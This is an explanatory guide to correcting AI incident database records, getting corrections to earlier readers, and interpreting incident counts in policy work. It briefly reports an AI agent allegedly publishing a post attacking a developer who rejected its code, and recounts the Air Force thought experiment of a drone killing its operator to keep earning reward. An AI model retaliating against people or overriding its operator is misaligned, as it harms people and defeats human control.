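A correction also has to distinguish a false claim from an unsupported one. A quotation is false if the person never spoke or wrote the words. A claim that an AI agent acted alone may be unsupported without being false, because its operator might later confirm it. Calling that claim "incorrect" would make the correction itself inaccurate.

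A record's title deserves as much care as its description. In 2014, Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues published experiments in which misleading headlines affected what people remembered and inferred even when the article was accurate. A cautious note can't be expected to undo the effect of a title that still states the old claim.

False quotations are an exception to the advice about repeating errors. Readers need to know that the quotation existed and that the person didn't say it, but a program could copy the words from a correction note and attribute them to that person again. The note can describe the quotation instead, while the version history keeps the exact words, labeled as false, so that anyone who copied them earlier can identify them.

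### A worked example

The record below is imaginary, though it resembles the AI Incident Database's record of the attack on Scott Shambaugh. The imaginary record's first version was based on a single news article. On 20 May the publisher withdrew the article because Jonas Petrek, a developer, had never said what it quoted him as saying. The editor then found that the article had no evidence for its claim that the agent had acted on its own. The blog post still exists, and Petrek has published an account of what happened.

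| Field | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Autonomous AI Agent Attacked Volunteer Developer Online After He Rejected Its Code | Blog Post Attributed to AI Agent Accused Volunteer Developer of Prejudice After Code Rejection |
| Description | On 3 May 2026, an AI agent decided on its own to publish a blog post attacking Jonas Petrek, a volunteer developer, after he rejected its code. Petrek said the agent had "set out to destroy my name". | On 3 May 2026, an account that described itself as an AI agent published a blog post attacking Jonas Petrek, a volunteer who maintains free mapping software. Petrek had rejected the account's code the day before. The post accused him of prejudice against AI. Petrek attributed it to an AI agent and said it could harm his reputation. Nobody has identified the account's operator or established whether a person wrote, requested or approved the post.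 Corrected 21 May 2026; see editor's note. |
| Baseline report | The news article | Petrek's own account |
| Implicated system | AI agent systems | Generative AI systems |

The new description is about 490 characters long, so the pointer to the note fits within AIID's usual length. The system tag changes because Atherton and McGregor reserve "AI agent systems" for cases with evidence that a system carried out several consequential steps, and an account's description of itself isn't enough. The dated note would read:

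> **21 May 2026: Corrected.** No source establishes whether the account acted on its own or a person directed it. This record previously stated that the account acted on its own and attributed to Jonas Petrek a sentence he did not say. Both claims came from a news article that its publisher withdrew on 20 May. Petrek's own description of events is now the baseline report. He attributes the post to an AI agent, but nobody has publicly identified the model.

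The version entry holds the details that would clutter the note:

| Item | Version entry |
|---|---|
| Version | 2, replacing version 1 of 6 May 2026 |
| Fields changed | Title, description, baseline report, implicated system |
| Reasons | False quotation; unsupported claim that the agent acted alone |
| Evidence | Publisher's retraction notice; Petrek's denial |
| Previous text | Full title and description, with the quotation labelled "not said by Petrek" |
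| Source status | News article kept and labelled "withdrawn by publisher, 20 May 2026" |
| Labels to review | Any automatic classification of who or what caused the harm |

The last row is there because other labels can depend on the same false claim. For example, the AI Incident Database's record of the Ars Technica retraction includes a machine-made label for whether a human or an AI was the main cause. In the imaginary case, a classifier that read the first version would probably have chosen AI, and that label would remain after the editor fixed the text.

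The record can stay because AIID accepts alleged incidents and Petrek alleges that an AI agent was involved. If someone showed that a person posing as an AI had written the post by hand, the event would no longer qualify. The editor should remove it from the incident totals but keep a page at the same address with the date and reason for the removal, as CVE does for rejected entries.

### When the record names a person

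A false record can itself harm someone. The AI Incident Database (AIID) gives people their own pages, which list the incidents they appear in. Its page *Scott Shambaugh* has a heading for incidents that allegedly harmed him. People can also be listed as alleged deployers, so a mistake in that field could present a bystander as responsible for a harm.

Under Atherton and McGregor's rules, editors reduce this risk by tagging a group of harmed people first and adding a name only if it materially improves the record. If a news story about a scam names an elderly victim, the tag "elderly scam victims" is enough. Naming makes more sense for a plaintiff who has gone public or a lawyer who signed a faulty brief. Editors can apply the same test when they make a correction. If the false quotation was the only reason to name someone, they should remove the name too.

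Merging entries can also attach a person to the wrong event. AIID's merge tool suggests pairs with similar names, and editors can't undo a merge through the ordinary interface. If they merged the entries for two people called Maria Silva, one would be linked to the other's incidents. Atherton and McGregor tell editors who discover such a mistake to stop editing, because recovery may require work on the database itself.

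A complaint doesn't always prove an error. Someone can usually show that a quotation doesn't match a recording, but a company director who denies having approved a harmful system may be wrong or lying. In such cases a database could follow VulDB, one of the organisations that assign CVE numbers. When VulDB accepts that a challenge is reasonable, it flags the entry as disputed and publishes the challenger's reasoning. An incident editor could also hide a person's name while checking a serious accusation against them, then restore it with their reply if the evidence supports the accusation.

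Some evidence about reputations is encouraging. *Do False Allegations Persist?* (Ecker and Rodricks, 2020) found that retracted accusations no longer affected participants' reported impressions of the accused person. But those participants had seen the retraction, so the finding offers little reassurance to someone whose employer saw only the original record.

If the database named the wrong person, keeping a full public history can prolong the harm, because the old version still links that person's name to the accusation. The public entry should read "name removed: wrong person identified", and only editors should be able to open the earlier text. The attached articles may also print the name, so the editor can hide the stored copies from public view, with a label explaining why, and keep them unaltered for later checking.

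## Getting a correction to people who saw the error

A corrected record helps only the people who open it after the correction, so an analyst who copied the old version into a spreadsheet and hasn't returned to the record still has the error.

People often confuse three measures of how well corrections work. The first is the share of errors that anyone corrects. The second is the share of people exposed to an error who later see its correction. The third is the share of people seeing the correction who then change their minds or change what they have written. A newspaper could correct every mistake and still reach almost none of the readers it misled. Nobody appears to have measured any of the three for incident records, so the figures below come from newspapers, social media and medical research.

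### How often newspapers correct their errors

The best-known figures come from Scott Maier, a journalism professor at the University of Oregon, who sent published articles to their sources and asked about mistakes. In a study of 14 US newspapers and 4,800 articles, summarised by Neue Zürcher Zeitung (2006), the sources judged that 61% of local reports and features contained factual inaccuracies.

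Maier then looked at how often newspapers corrected such mistakes. He sent questionnaires to the main sources of 3,600 articles, and about 70% of them answered, according to Wilson Quarterly. Slate lists the ten papers, from the *Boulder Daily Camera* to the *Philadelphia Inquirer*. Newswatch's *New revelation* (2007) reported that fewer than 2% of the flawed articles received a correction. Wilson Quarterly gives a total of 2,615 errors and Newswatch gives 1,220, perhaps because one is a count of individual errors and the other a count of articles. Readers who want to quote a total can check it in Maier's paper.

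Few sources report the errors they find. In an earlier study of the *News & Observer*, 262 sources told Maier that they had found mistakes, but only 1% had contacted the paper about them, according to WNYC Studios. In the ten-paper study, 130 sources asked for a correction and the papers published four. Maier wrote in Nieman Lab that the *Washington Post*'s ombudsman discovered a backlog of hundreds of correction requests, a few dating from 2004.

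These studies are about twenty years old, and they let the articles' own sources decide what counted as an error. Those sources may have been touchy about small things. A news site today can also fix a sentence in seconds without publishing a notice. The 2% figure is therefore a poor estimate of the current rate, but it is still a good reason for an incident editor not to assume that an uncorrected article is accurate. A program that monitors reports for corrections can find only the errors that outlets have chosen to fix.

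### Why equal numbers of shares can hide a tiny overlap

Researchers often compare how widely a false claim and its corrections spread on social media. *The Role of the Crowd in Countering Misinformation* (2020) did this for four months of tweets about Covid-19. False tweets about 5G mobile networks and tweets that countered them were about equally common and received comparable engagement overall.

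Even if as many people see a correction as saw the false claim, the correction may not have reached anyone who believed the claim. Suppose a platform has a million users, of whom 10,000 see a false post and 10,000 see a correction. The ratio is one to one, however much the two groups overlap. If they are the same 10,000 people, the correction reached everyone who saw the false post. If it circulated only among people who follow fact-checkers, it may have reached none of them. If chance decided who saw it, it would have reached about 1% of them, or 100 people. Counts of posts or shares are even weaker evidence, because one post may have ten readers and another a million.

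Measuring the overlap between people who saw an error and people who saw its correction requires data on individuals. The political scientists Guess, Nyhan and Reifler tracked Americans' visits to untrustworthy news sites around the 2016 election. Poynter (2018) quotes an early version of their study, in which they "almost never observe respondents reading a fact-check of a specific claim" from a false article they had read. In a later version, 44% of the people who visited an untrustworthy site also visited a fact-checking site during the study. Comparing only the audiences of the two kinds of site would therefore overstate how many people saw a correction of what they had read. Website visits don't capture corrections that people heard on television or from friends, so the true overlap was probably somewhat higher.

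### Corrections attached to the error

A correction attached to the false post should reach more of the people who saw the error. X, formerly Twitter, does this with Community Notes. Volunteers write short notes on posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate the notes. X displays a note publicly only if raters who have usually disagreed in the past agree that it is helpful.

Displayed notes reduce sharing. Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2024), in *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media*, used data on 237,677 posts to compare posts that received a visible note with similar posts that didn't. Notes reduced reposts by an average of 62% after they appeared. Renault, Restrepo-Amariles and Troussel-Clément (2024), in *Collaboratively adding context to social media posts*, found a reduction of almost half.

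But the notes come late. In the data of Chuai and colleagues, the median note appeared 18.1 hours after the post, while a post with a note collected half of its first 36 hours' reposts in 6.25 hours on average. Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues (2025), in *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X*, review research on the system and cite an estimate that a post has typically reached 80% of its audience before its note appears. If a note then prevents 62% of the remaining spread, it reduces the total by only about 12%:

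0.20 × 0.62 ≈ 0.12

*Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) calls it curious that one group of researchers reported a reduction of about 61% in one paper and no effect on engagement in another. These results may not conflict, because a note can greatly reduce sharing after it appears and still barely change the total.

Estimates of the delay range from six hours to two weeks, partly because researchers time different things. Fortune (2025) reported a study by the research group DDIA in which notes took an average of 14 days to go live in 2025, down from more than 100 days in 2022. A few very slow notes can raise an average considerably, and in Chuai and colleagues' data the average delay was 61.4 hours, more than three times the median. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* covers September 2025 to March 2026 and measures the time until a note received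 a verdict. The median was 6.0 hours for notes written by AI and 6.3 hours for those written by people, so using AI to write notes did little to shorten the wait for human ratings.

Most notes never appear; in Chuai and colleagues' data, only 10.1% did. ISD, a think tank that studies disinformation, sampled widely shared false claims about two hurricanes in 2024 and found visible notes on 10% of them, with an average delay of 46 hours. In *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, DiResta describes a 2026 rumour about the vote count that reached the US president. Volunteers and AI tools wrote 60 notes on it, 51 of them accurate, but X displayed none. Raters had seen most of the notes but couldn't agree on them. Notes that are displayed may later disappear. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) found that notes that later disappeared had attracted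 89.5% more ratings immediately after display, compared with 17.3% more for notes that stayed up.

An incident database can correct a date without agreement between political opponents, so it can avoid the worst of these delays. But an editor who corrects a record two weeks after publication may still miss most of the people who opened it because the incident was in the news.

### Whether a public note changes what authors do

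Some authors delete a post after it receives a note. University of Rochester's *The most effective online fact-checkers?* describes a study of 264,600 posts on X, which displays a note publicly only if its score reaches 0.4. Notes just above and just below that threshold should be of similar quality, but authors were 32% more likely to delete posts with public notes. Only the volunteers can see notes below the threshold, so many authors may not have known about them. The study is therefore good evidence that a public correction works better than a hidden one, but it doesn't compare a public correction with a private message to the author.

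Someone who deletes a post after a correction may not become more careful. Chuai, Renault and colleagues (2026) followed 19,854 accounts for four weeks before and after a note appeared on one of their posts, and compared them with similar accounts (*Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users*). They found no overall change in how much people posted or in how many of their posts a GPT model classified as misleading. The quarter of accounts with the most misleading earlier posts went on to post 10.2% more, and there was weaker evidence that they also produced more misleading posts. An older study in the review by Mohammadi and colleagues found that people posted less and wrote more reliably after receiving a note. The newer result deserves more weight because the researchers compared matched accounts over nearly two years and obtained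 similar results with several statistical methods.

A database editor mainly needs a user to fix one text, which is a smaller goal than changing the user's habits. But a user who corrects one claim taken from an old copy of the database may take another from the same copy a month later.

### Retractions that arrive after the attention has gone

Scientific retractions are much slower than Community Notes. *Media and social media attention to retracted articles according to Altmetric* (Serghiou, Marton and Ioannidis, 2021) reports a median of 457 days between an article's publication and its retraction.

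Few people are still discussing a paper online by the time it is retracted. In *Dynamics of Cross-Platform Attention to Retracted Papers*, Peng, Romero and Horvát (2021) compared mentions of 3,851 retracted papers with mentions of similar papers from the same journals, across social media, news sites, blogs and reference sites such as Wikipedia. The retracted papers had received more attention after publication, even in news outlets known for good science reporting. But 93.6% of them had no mentions in the last month before retraction. Apart from posts about the retraction itself, they received no more attention than the comparison papers just before or just after retraction. Peng and colleagues conclude that retraction does not reduce online attention to flawed papers, mainly because most of that attention has already faded.

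Totals can also mislead in the study by Serghiou and colleagues, because they hide how rarely a retraction notice drew more attention than an article that had become popular. Across all 3,097 pairs of articles and notices, the article drew more attention 1,056 times and the notice 1,016 times. Among the 168 popular articles, the article drew more attention 156 times and the notice 12 times. One paper about branding school lunches received 743 uncritical tweets after its retraction, and 742 were retweets of a single sentence about stickers persuading children to choose fruit over cookies.

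However, people can still find and cite a paper that nobody has tweeted about for a year, so even a late retraction can do some good. *Are Widely Known Findings Easier to Retract?* (2025) compared retracted papers with matched ones and found that highly cited papers lost more citations after retraction than obscure ones did. Incident records probably get many readers in the first days and then a few researchers over several years. Correcting the page helps those researchers even if the correction comes late, but people who have already used the record need a message telling them about it.

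### What happened when researchers sent messages

Medicine provides the most direct tests of whether corrections reach people who saw the error, because its reviews and treatment guidelines list the trials they rely on. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* describes a 2025 project that traced 1,330 retracted trials into 847 systematic reviews, which pool the results of earlier studies. The retracted trials had changed whether the pooled result was statistically significant in 16% of the affected analyses. Only about 5% of reviews are corrected after a retraction.

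In a randomised trial, Avenell and co-authors tested whether telling people about retractions would help. They found 88 reviews and guidelines that had relied on 27 retracted clinical trials by the Japanese researchers Yoshihiro Sato and Jun Iwamoto, mostly on preventing fractures, apparently without knowing of the retractions. Two members of the team separately assessed each publication and concluded that removing the retracted trials would probably change the findings of 45 of the 88, 39 of them substantially.

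In autumn 2020 the team began e-mailing authors about 86 of these publications. Each message identified the publication, listed the retracted trials it cited, and included a copy with those citations highlighted. The team asked recipients to confirm receipt and say whether they thought any action was necessary, but did not give its own judgement of how much the findings would change. It sent up to three monthly e-mails and stopped as soon as anyone replied. A random half of the messages also went to the journal's editor, and the team separately randomised whether messages went to one author or up to three.

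| Result | Publications |
|---|---|
| Someone replied | 44 of 86 (51%) |
| Replied when one author received the e-mail | 18 of 45 (40%) |
| Replied when up to three authors received it | 26 of 41 (63%) |
| Published a notice, letter or retraction within a year | 9 of 86 (10%) |
| The same, where the findings would probably change | 5 of 44 (11%) |

Copying in the editor made no difference, and authors whose findings were at risk acted about as rarely as everyone else. For 12 publications, the people who replied thought the retracted trials had little or no effect, though the team had judged the effect substantial in three of those cases. Others replied that their review was too old to reopen or that they lacked the resources to redo the analysis. For four publications, the people who replied asked what they should do. Five of the nine successes were incomplete because the original publication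 had no link to the new notice.

Every publication in the trial received an e-mail, so the result doesn't show how many would have acted without one. The e-mails probably helped a little, because nobody who replied mentioned a correction already in progress, and 10% is roughly double the usual rate for reviews. The sample is too small to rule out a modest benefit from copying in an editor.

A much larger trial measured a different outcome, the rate of new citations to retracted articles. It used RetractoBot, a program from the Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science at the University of Oxford that automatically e-mails authors who have cited a paper that was later retracted. DeVito, Cunningham and Goldacre, in *Notifying Authors That They Have Cited a Retracted Article*, randomly divided 15,921 retracted articles into two groups and sent e-mails about the articles in one group. The program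 delivered 246,749 messages in early 2024. Over a year of follow-up, articles in the two groups gained new citations at nearly the same rate, and the small difference was well within what chance could produce.

This disappointing result doesn't mean that recipients ignored the message. DeVito and colleagues counted new citations by anyone, including authors who had never cited the article before and so received no e-mail. Some recipients may have had no plans to cite the article again. The trial also didn't measure whether recipients corrected the papers they had already published. It does show that people often don't know about retractions. Of the 15,667 people who answered a survey question in the e-mail, 80.6% had not known about any of the retractions it listed. They may not be typical, since there was only about one answer for every 16 messages.

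### How the shares multiply

The share of affected texts that end up corrected is the share of authors who see the correction, times the share of that group who accept it, times the share of those persuaded who act on it. The made-up numbers below illustrate this for a false claim that 200 reports and articles have taken from an incident record.

| What the database does | See it | Accept it | Act on it | All three | Texts corrected |
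|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects the page | 5% | 80% | 25% | 1% | 2 |
| Corrects the page and convinces every reader | 5% | 100% | 25% | 1.25% | 2 or 3 |
| Also e-mails known users | 50% | 80% | 25% | 10% | 20 |
| Also supplies a ready-made correction | 50% | 80% | 50% | 20% | 40 |

Good wording can reduce the continued influence of a false claim, but in this example perfect wording saves less than one extra text on average. The e-mails save 18, because the share of people who see the correction could rise much further. Undiscovered errors reduce the total further. If the database found only half of its errors, the 20% in the last row would fall to 10% across all errors, assuming the hidden ones had spread as widely as the others.

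### A procedure for an incident database

An editor can use these steps after correcting a material error. Smaller mistakes don't justify an e-mail.

1. **Keep a list of known users.** The database can offer people who download a snapshot the option of leaving an address. Every few months, an editor can also search for papers, policy documents and articles that name the database or link to its records. For each one, the list should hold the records used, the date of the copy and two or three contacts.
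2. **Write to them.** The message should go to up to three people at once, with a reminder after a month and another after two.
3. **Publish a dated change feed.** Each entry gives the record's number, the field, the old and new values, the reason and the date, in a form that programs can read.
4. **Use the channels that carried the error.** If the false claim appeared in a newsletter or a social media post, the correction belongs there too.
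5. **Record the replies.** The log should show who received a message, who answered and what they changed.

The list will never be complete, so the editor should ask each user on it who else has relied on their text. TechRound, for example, took its count of AIID's incidents from Cybernews, so telling only Cybernews about an error could leave TechRound's article unchanged.

Avenell and co-authors left recipients to work out how much the retractions mattered and what to do about them. An incident editor can do more of that work in advance. For the imaginary hospital whose software delayed forty appointments, a message might read:

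> Your report of 12 June states on page 14 that a hospital's AI tool cancelled forty appointments, but the tool actually delayed them. We corrected our record on 20 June, after finding that a newspaper had misquoted the hospital's chief executive. Your total for cancelled services should fall from 12 to 11. You could add this note: "Corrected: the tool delayed the appointments. An earlier version of this report stated that it cancelled them." Do you plan to correct the report?

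No trial has tested whether a ready-made note leads more people to act, but it addresses two of the obstacles that Avenell's correspondents mentioned, not knowing what to do and not having time to do it. The sender may matter too. *Angry but Accurate* (2026) cites research in which social media users were far more likely to accept a correction from someone they had a connection with than from a stranger. If one of the database's editors already corresponds with a user, that editor should write to them.

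The change feed is for users the database doesn't know about and for programs that work from snapshots. Each snapshot should carry its date, and the database should publish a list of material changes since then. A researcher with a copy from March can then quickly check whether any of the records in a study have changed. Like a correction note, the feed should leave out the words of false quotations and the names of wrongly identified people.

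Correcting an error in the channel where it appeared takes a little more than a new post. AIID publishes regular roundups of new incidents. If one contained an error, a correction at the top of the next would reach subscribers who still read the roundups, and a note on the old page would reach people who find it later through a search. On social media, the editor can publish a new post and also reply to the original, so that anyone who finds the original can see the correction.

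The log should record "no reply" separately from "declined", because a second contact might resolve a missing reply but not a refusal. The editor should also check the current wording of each user's text after three months and after a year. Three of the people who replied to Avenell and co-authors wrote that they planned to publish a notice, but none had done so a year later.

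## Using incident records in policy work

Policy documents often reduce incident records to a total, such as the number of incidents in a year. Readers can't tell from the total whether some of the records are wrong, repeated or about something else.

### Where the counts appear

The best-known total of AI incidents appears in the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey by Stanford University's HAI institute. One of its headline findings is that the AI Incident Database (AIID) recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. It also charts monthly incidents in AIM, the OECD's automated monitor, where the count peaked at 435 in January 2026.

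Other publications repeat the AIID figures. United Nations University cites the rise from 233 to 362 in an article arguing that trust in AI is not keeping pace with its abilities. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) republishes the Index's counts up to 2024. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), a paper on testing AI systems, takes the rise as a sign that companies deploy AI faster than anyone can check it. All three depend on one count by the same small team of editors, so they add no evidence beyond the database itself.

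The count also changes after publication. Stanford HAI and Our World in Data both warn that AIID keeps adding incidents to past years. TechRound's figure for 2025 was 346, not 362, probably because someone counted on a different day. The Index's 2024 edition listed 123 incidents for 2023, and the next edition listed 149. A writer who took the 2023 figure from the older edition and the 2024 figure from the newer one would report growth of 89% instead of 56%.

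The 2026 edition may have a similar problem. It gives 233 incidents for 2024, the same figure as the 2025 edition. If AIID's editors added more 2024 incidents in the meantime, the Index compared an old count with a new one, which exaggerates the growth.

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, published in November 2026 by the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, uses AIM's totals. It gives about 2,700 incidents and hazards for 2024, about 4,600 for 2025 and more than 4,600 for the first eight months of 2026. It cautions in a footnote that changes in coverage and collection can affect the totals, and that growth in records is not the same as growth in incidents. Yet a summary table includes rapidly rising incident numbers in its entry on the severity of criminal misuse. The records are good evidence that such harms keep happening, but poor evidence of how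 fast they are growing. Part of the rise from 2024 to 2025 may come from AIM's change of method in late 2024.

The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts AIM's data into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of coverage. Shares are less sensitive than counts to a change in method that affects every theme equally, but they can mislead because a theme's share can fall while its number of stories rises. If privacy stories rose from 100 out of 1,000 to 150 out of 3,000, their share would fall from 10% to 5%.

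Ranking harms by either measure favours visible harms. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* found that incidents involving children tend to become public when the harm is obvious or alarming, as with sexual deepfakes. Slower harms, such as a child's growing dependence on a chatbot, are less likely to become public.

US advocates of AI incident reporting laws have cited gaps in the existing databases, an argument that doesn't depend on any count being exact. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, argues that databases built from news probably hold a small fraction of incidents and suit public accountability better than government analysis. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (2025) links to the AI Incident Database (AIID) and describes a bill, passed by a House committee in September 2024, that would require a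 report on how to set up an incident database. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) describes similar calls from several other groups.

The AI Incident Database's publications differ on what its records can support. In an essay on its achievements, the database calls itself "the world's standard measure of AI harms in the real world" and mentions that the *Guardian* relied on its analysis to report that deepfake fraud had reached an "industrial scale". In their guide, Atherton and McGregor write that the database is weakest when people treat it as a complete statistical census. The guide's description is safer for policy work because nobody knows what share of incidents the database records or whether that share is stable.

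Records can support other kinds of policy argument. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) accepted that sampling bias heavily affects the AIID's statistics, so they studied how companies, victims and lawmakers reacted to 962 of its incidents. Deepfake cases in which nobody could identify the developer or deployer seemed to prompt the most demand for legislation, while many incidents involving large technology companies drew few or no formal responses. These findings may not hold beyond the documented cases, but a lawmaker can check them by reading the reports.

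### How accurate records can produce a misleading number

Mengesha and colleagues tried out their method on conversations in which US users seek support from chatbots about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They asked in how many of these the chatbot encourages such thoughts or fails to discourage them, and compared 2024 with 2025.

For 2024, the program found two matching incidents in AIID, both individual suicides, for a harm count of 2. For 2025, it found 12 incidents with a harm count between 10,014 and 110,025. Taken at face value, these counts would mean that harm grew at least 5,000-fold in a year.

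The researchers then read the 12 matches. Six were individual cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts, and three were reports of safety tests in which chatbots gave harmful answers. The other three were composite narratives. The first covered an American Psychological Association warning about Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters. The second covered an OpenAI statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts, and the third covered an assessment of harmful chatbot characters on several platforms. The second and third account for nearly all of the 2025 count.

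The program produced a misleading total by adding a real figure that OpenAI published to a count of harmful conversations. That figure counts users who show signs of suicidal thoughts. These users might receive a harmful answer, but many of them will have received a good one.

AIM's results had more duplicates. The researchers downloaded its entries on US incidents in which chatbots or generated content had led to death, injury or psychological harm. After cleaning, the eight matching entries for 2024 came down to one individual case, and the 77 for 2025 came down to three.

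| What someone counts | 2024 | 2025 | Apparent growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated harms in AIID | 2 | 10,014–110,025 | At least 5,000-fold |
| Matching records in AIID | 2 | 12 | 6-fold |
| Individual cases in AIID | 2 | 6 | 3-fold |
| Matching records in AIM | 8 | 77 | Nearly 10-fold |
| Individual cases in AIM | 1 | 3 | 3-fold |

Both databases show a threefold rise in individual cases, but one more AIM case in 2024 would have cut its growth to 1.5-fold.

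Mengesha and colleagues also estimated the number of harmful conversations without the databases:

1. They estimated that weekly US users of all chatbots rose from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025.
2. They took OpenAI's figure that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. This gave about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
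3. They used OpenAI's test results to estimate how often the chatbot answered badly: 60% of the time until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

The estimate was about 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025, a 1.7-fold rise. The share of relevant conversations that went badly fell from 60% to about 33%. By this estimate, chatbots became safer per conversation, but more people received harmful answers because many more people used them. A regulator who saw only AIID's harm count might conclude that chatbots had become thousands of times more dangerous.

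The estimate is rough. OpenAI's test used conversations the company considered challenging, so bad answers may be less common in ordinary ones. The researchers also applied ChatGPT's rates to its competitors and used an October 2025 figure for both years. After allowing for uncertainty, they gave a 59% probability that use was growing while harm per use was falling, and a 10% probability that harm per use was rising. The remaining 32% covers results too close to call.

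### When a count is a lower bound

Mengesha and colleagues still treat the databases as a lower bound on harm. They argue that news coverage misses so many cases that even a database with some duplicates probably holds fewer cases than occurred. Elsewhere they claim more strongly that "the true harm cannot fall below what has already been recorded".

The stronger version holds only if the records are true and distinct. Suppose a database has *N* matching records, of which *F* are false or off the subject and *D* are duplicates, and suppose it misses *M* real cases. Then:

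true number = *N* − *F* − *D* + *M*

The raw count *N* is therefore a lower bound only if the database omits at least as many real cases as it wrongly includes (*M* ≥ *F* + *D*).

A broad total of recorded AI incidents is almost certainly no higher than the real number, even if some records are false. If a hypothetical 6% of the 362 incidents in AIID for 2025 were false, the count would include about 22 that never happened. The database would need to have missed only 22 real incidents worldwide for the real total to reach 362.

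Using a record count as a minimum requires more care when the question is narrow. AIM's 77 matches for 2025 contained three individual cases, so 77 is a lower bound only if AIM missed at least 74 others. That is very likely for harmful conversations, which probably number in the millions. It is much less certain if a policy writer uses 77 as a minimum number of deaths.

A false lower bound can also distort a statistical estimate. The researchers' model discards any value for harm below the bound. Their 2025 estimate was 4 million, with a range of 2 million to 8 million, so even a bound of 110,025 makes no difference. But if the best estimate for a rarer harm were 50 cases, with a 95% range of 25 to 100, a false bound of 77 in the same kind of model would discard about 89% of the probability and leave only the highest values.

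Lower bounds on the number of incidents can't establish a trend. If at least two cases occurred in 2024 and at least six in 2025, the true number could still have fallen from 1,000 to 500.

The safest minimum is the number of distinct cases that someone has checked. For 2025, that is the six individual cases in AIID. Adding AIM's three would be a mistake because the two databases may describe the same people. Some such cases also rest on undecided lawsuits, so "six reported cases" is more accurate than "six people harmed by chatbots".

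### False details in speeches and government reports

A single false detail can support a policy argument, even one that doesn't rely on incident counts. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described a simulated drone to a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. He said the drone earned points for destroying missile sites and killed its operator for ordering it not to attack. News outlets reported this as a test the Air Force had run.

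The Air Force denied running any such simulation. On 2 June the Society added a note to its online summary of the conference, explaining that Hamilton had misspoken and that the story was a thought experiment from outside the military. Hamilton still maintained that the outcome was plausible and that nobody needed to run the experiment to see that.

His position is reasonable in that a thought experiment can illustrate how a badly designed reward might lead to harm, but it can't show that a system has behaved that way. Someone who read only the first news stories could still describe the thought experiment as a real test in a speech or briefing, and the audience would mistake an imagined result for an observed one.

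In 2025 Sweden's deputy prime minister, Ebba Busch, gave a major speech containing a quotation that ChatGPT had made up. OECD's *Swedish Deputy PM Uses AI-Fabricated Quote in Speech, Issues Public Apology* (2025), an AIM entry, reports that she attributed the quotation to the journalist Elina Pahnke and later apologised. The entry mentions no change to the speech or its argument. It also leaves out the quotation, so readers can't judge how much the argument depended on it. They could find out by rereading the passage without the quotation, but not from the apology.

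AIM counts the event as an incident, but its models gave that label to only four of the eight listed articles and labelled the other four as complementary information. One different label could have removed the event from the totals that policy reports quote.

Invented references have also appeared in government reports. In May 2025 the US government published *The MAHA Report* on children's health, and the news site NOTUS found that some of the studies cited in the report did not exist. The *Washington Post* found traces of ChatGPT in the web addresses of some references. Officials called the problem one of citations and formatting, replaced references, and said the substance was unchanged.

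In Australia, the consulting firm Deloitte reviewed an automated system for penalising welfare recipients who miss their obligations. Its 2025 report for the employment department cited works that didn't exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, pointed out the errors. The department then published a corrected version that disclosed the use of a GPT-4o tool and kept the same recommendations. Deloitte refunded part of its fee.

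Both corrections changed the text but kept the conclusions. That can be justified if other evidence already supported each conclusion. But an author looking for a real study to replace an invented one already knows what result they need, and may overlook research that contradicts it. A better correction would list every claim that cited an invented source and either give the independent evidence for it or withdraw it.

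### A procedure for policy writers

The steps below combine the advice for researchers from Atherton and McGregor with the lessons of the self-harm example:

1. **Write the question down before searching.** It should specify who or what is at risk, what exposes them, which harm counts and over what period.
2. **Save the records and note the date.** Cite each incident page with its access date, along with the underlying reports. Take the totals for all years from the same copy of the database.
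3. **Read the reports behind the records.** If there are too many, read every record the document names and a random sample of the rest.
4. **Separate allegations from findings.** Mark each claim as an allegation, an admission, a settlement or an official finding, and keep that label in the final text.
5. **Count events.** Remove duplicates, safety tests and composite narratives, using the same rules for every year.
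6. **Recompute the conclusion without the doubtful records.** If it changes, either weaken it or explain which records it depends on.
7. **Check the live pages again just before publication.** An editor may have corrected or merged a record since the first search.

Suppose a health ministry's briefing reports that AI scheduling tools cancelled hospital appointments in eight incidents in 2025 and twelve in 2026, a rise of 50%. One of the twelve happened at the imaginary hospital whose tool only delayed appointments, another is a duplicate, and a third is an article about a general trend. One of the eight is also a duplicate. The corrected totals are seven and nine, a rise of 29%.

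Two of the nine 2026 incidents are based only on pending lawsuits. Without them, each year has seven incidents, so the rise depends on two unproven allegations. The briefing could instead state: "As of 5 December 2026, the AI Incident Database held nine distinct incidents of this kind for 2026, two of them based on pending lawsuits. The numbers are too small to establish a trend." Checking all 20 original records would take about 5 to 13 hours, based on the earlier rough estimate of 15 to 39 minutes each.

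Even a correct count of incidents doesn't show whether a product is dangerous. Atherton and McGregor warn against treating counts as safety rates without knowing how much people use each system. They also point out that a product can keep its name while the technology behind it changes, so a chatbot's incidents from 2022 may reveal little about the version on sale in 2026.

### Reports the public cannot see

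A lack of public records is weak evidence that nothing happened, partly because many mandatory reports, such as those under the EU's AI Act, are not public. A US bill from Representative Nathaniel Moran would require AI companies to report certain dangerous incidents to the Commerce Department within seven days, according to PYMNTS, a trade news site. The department would have to tell Congress about the most serious threats within 48 hours.

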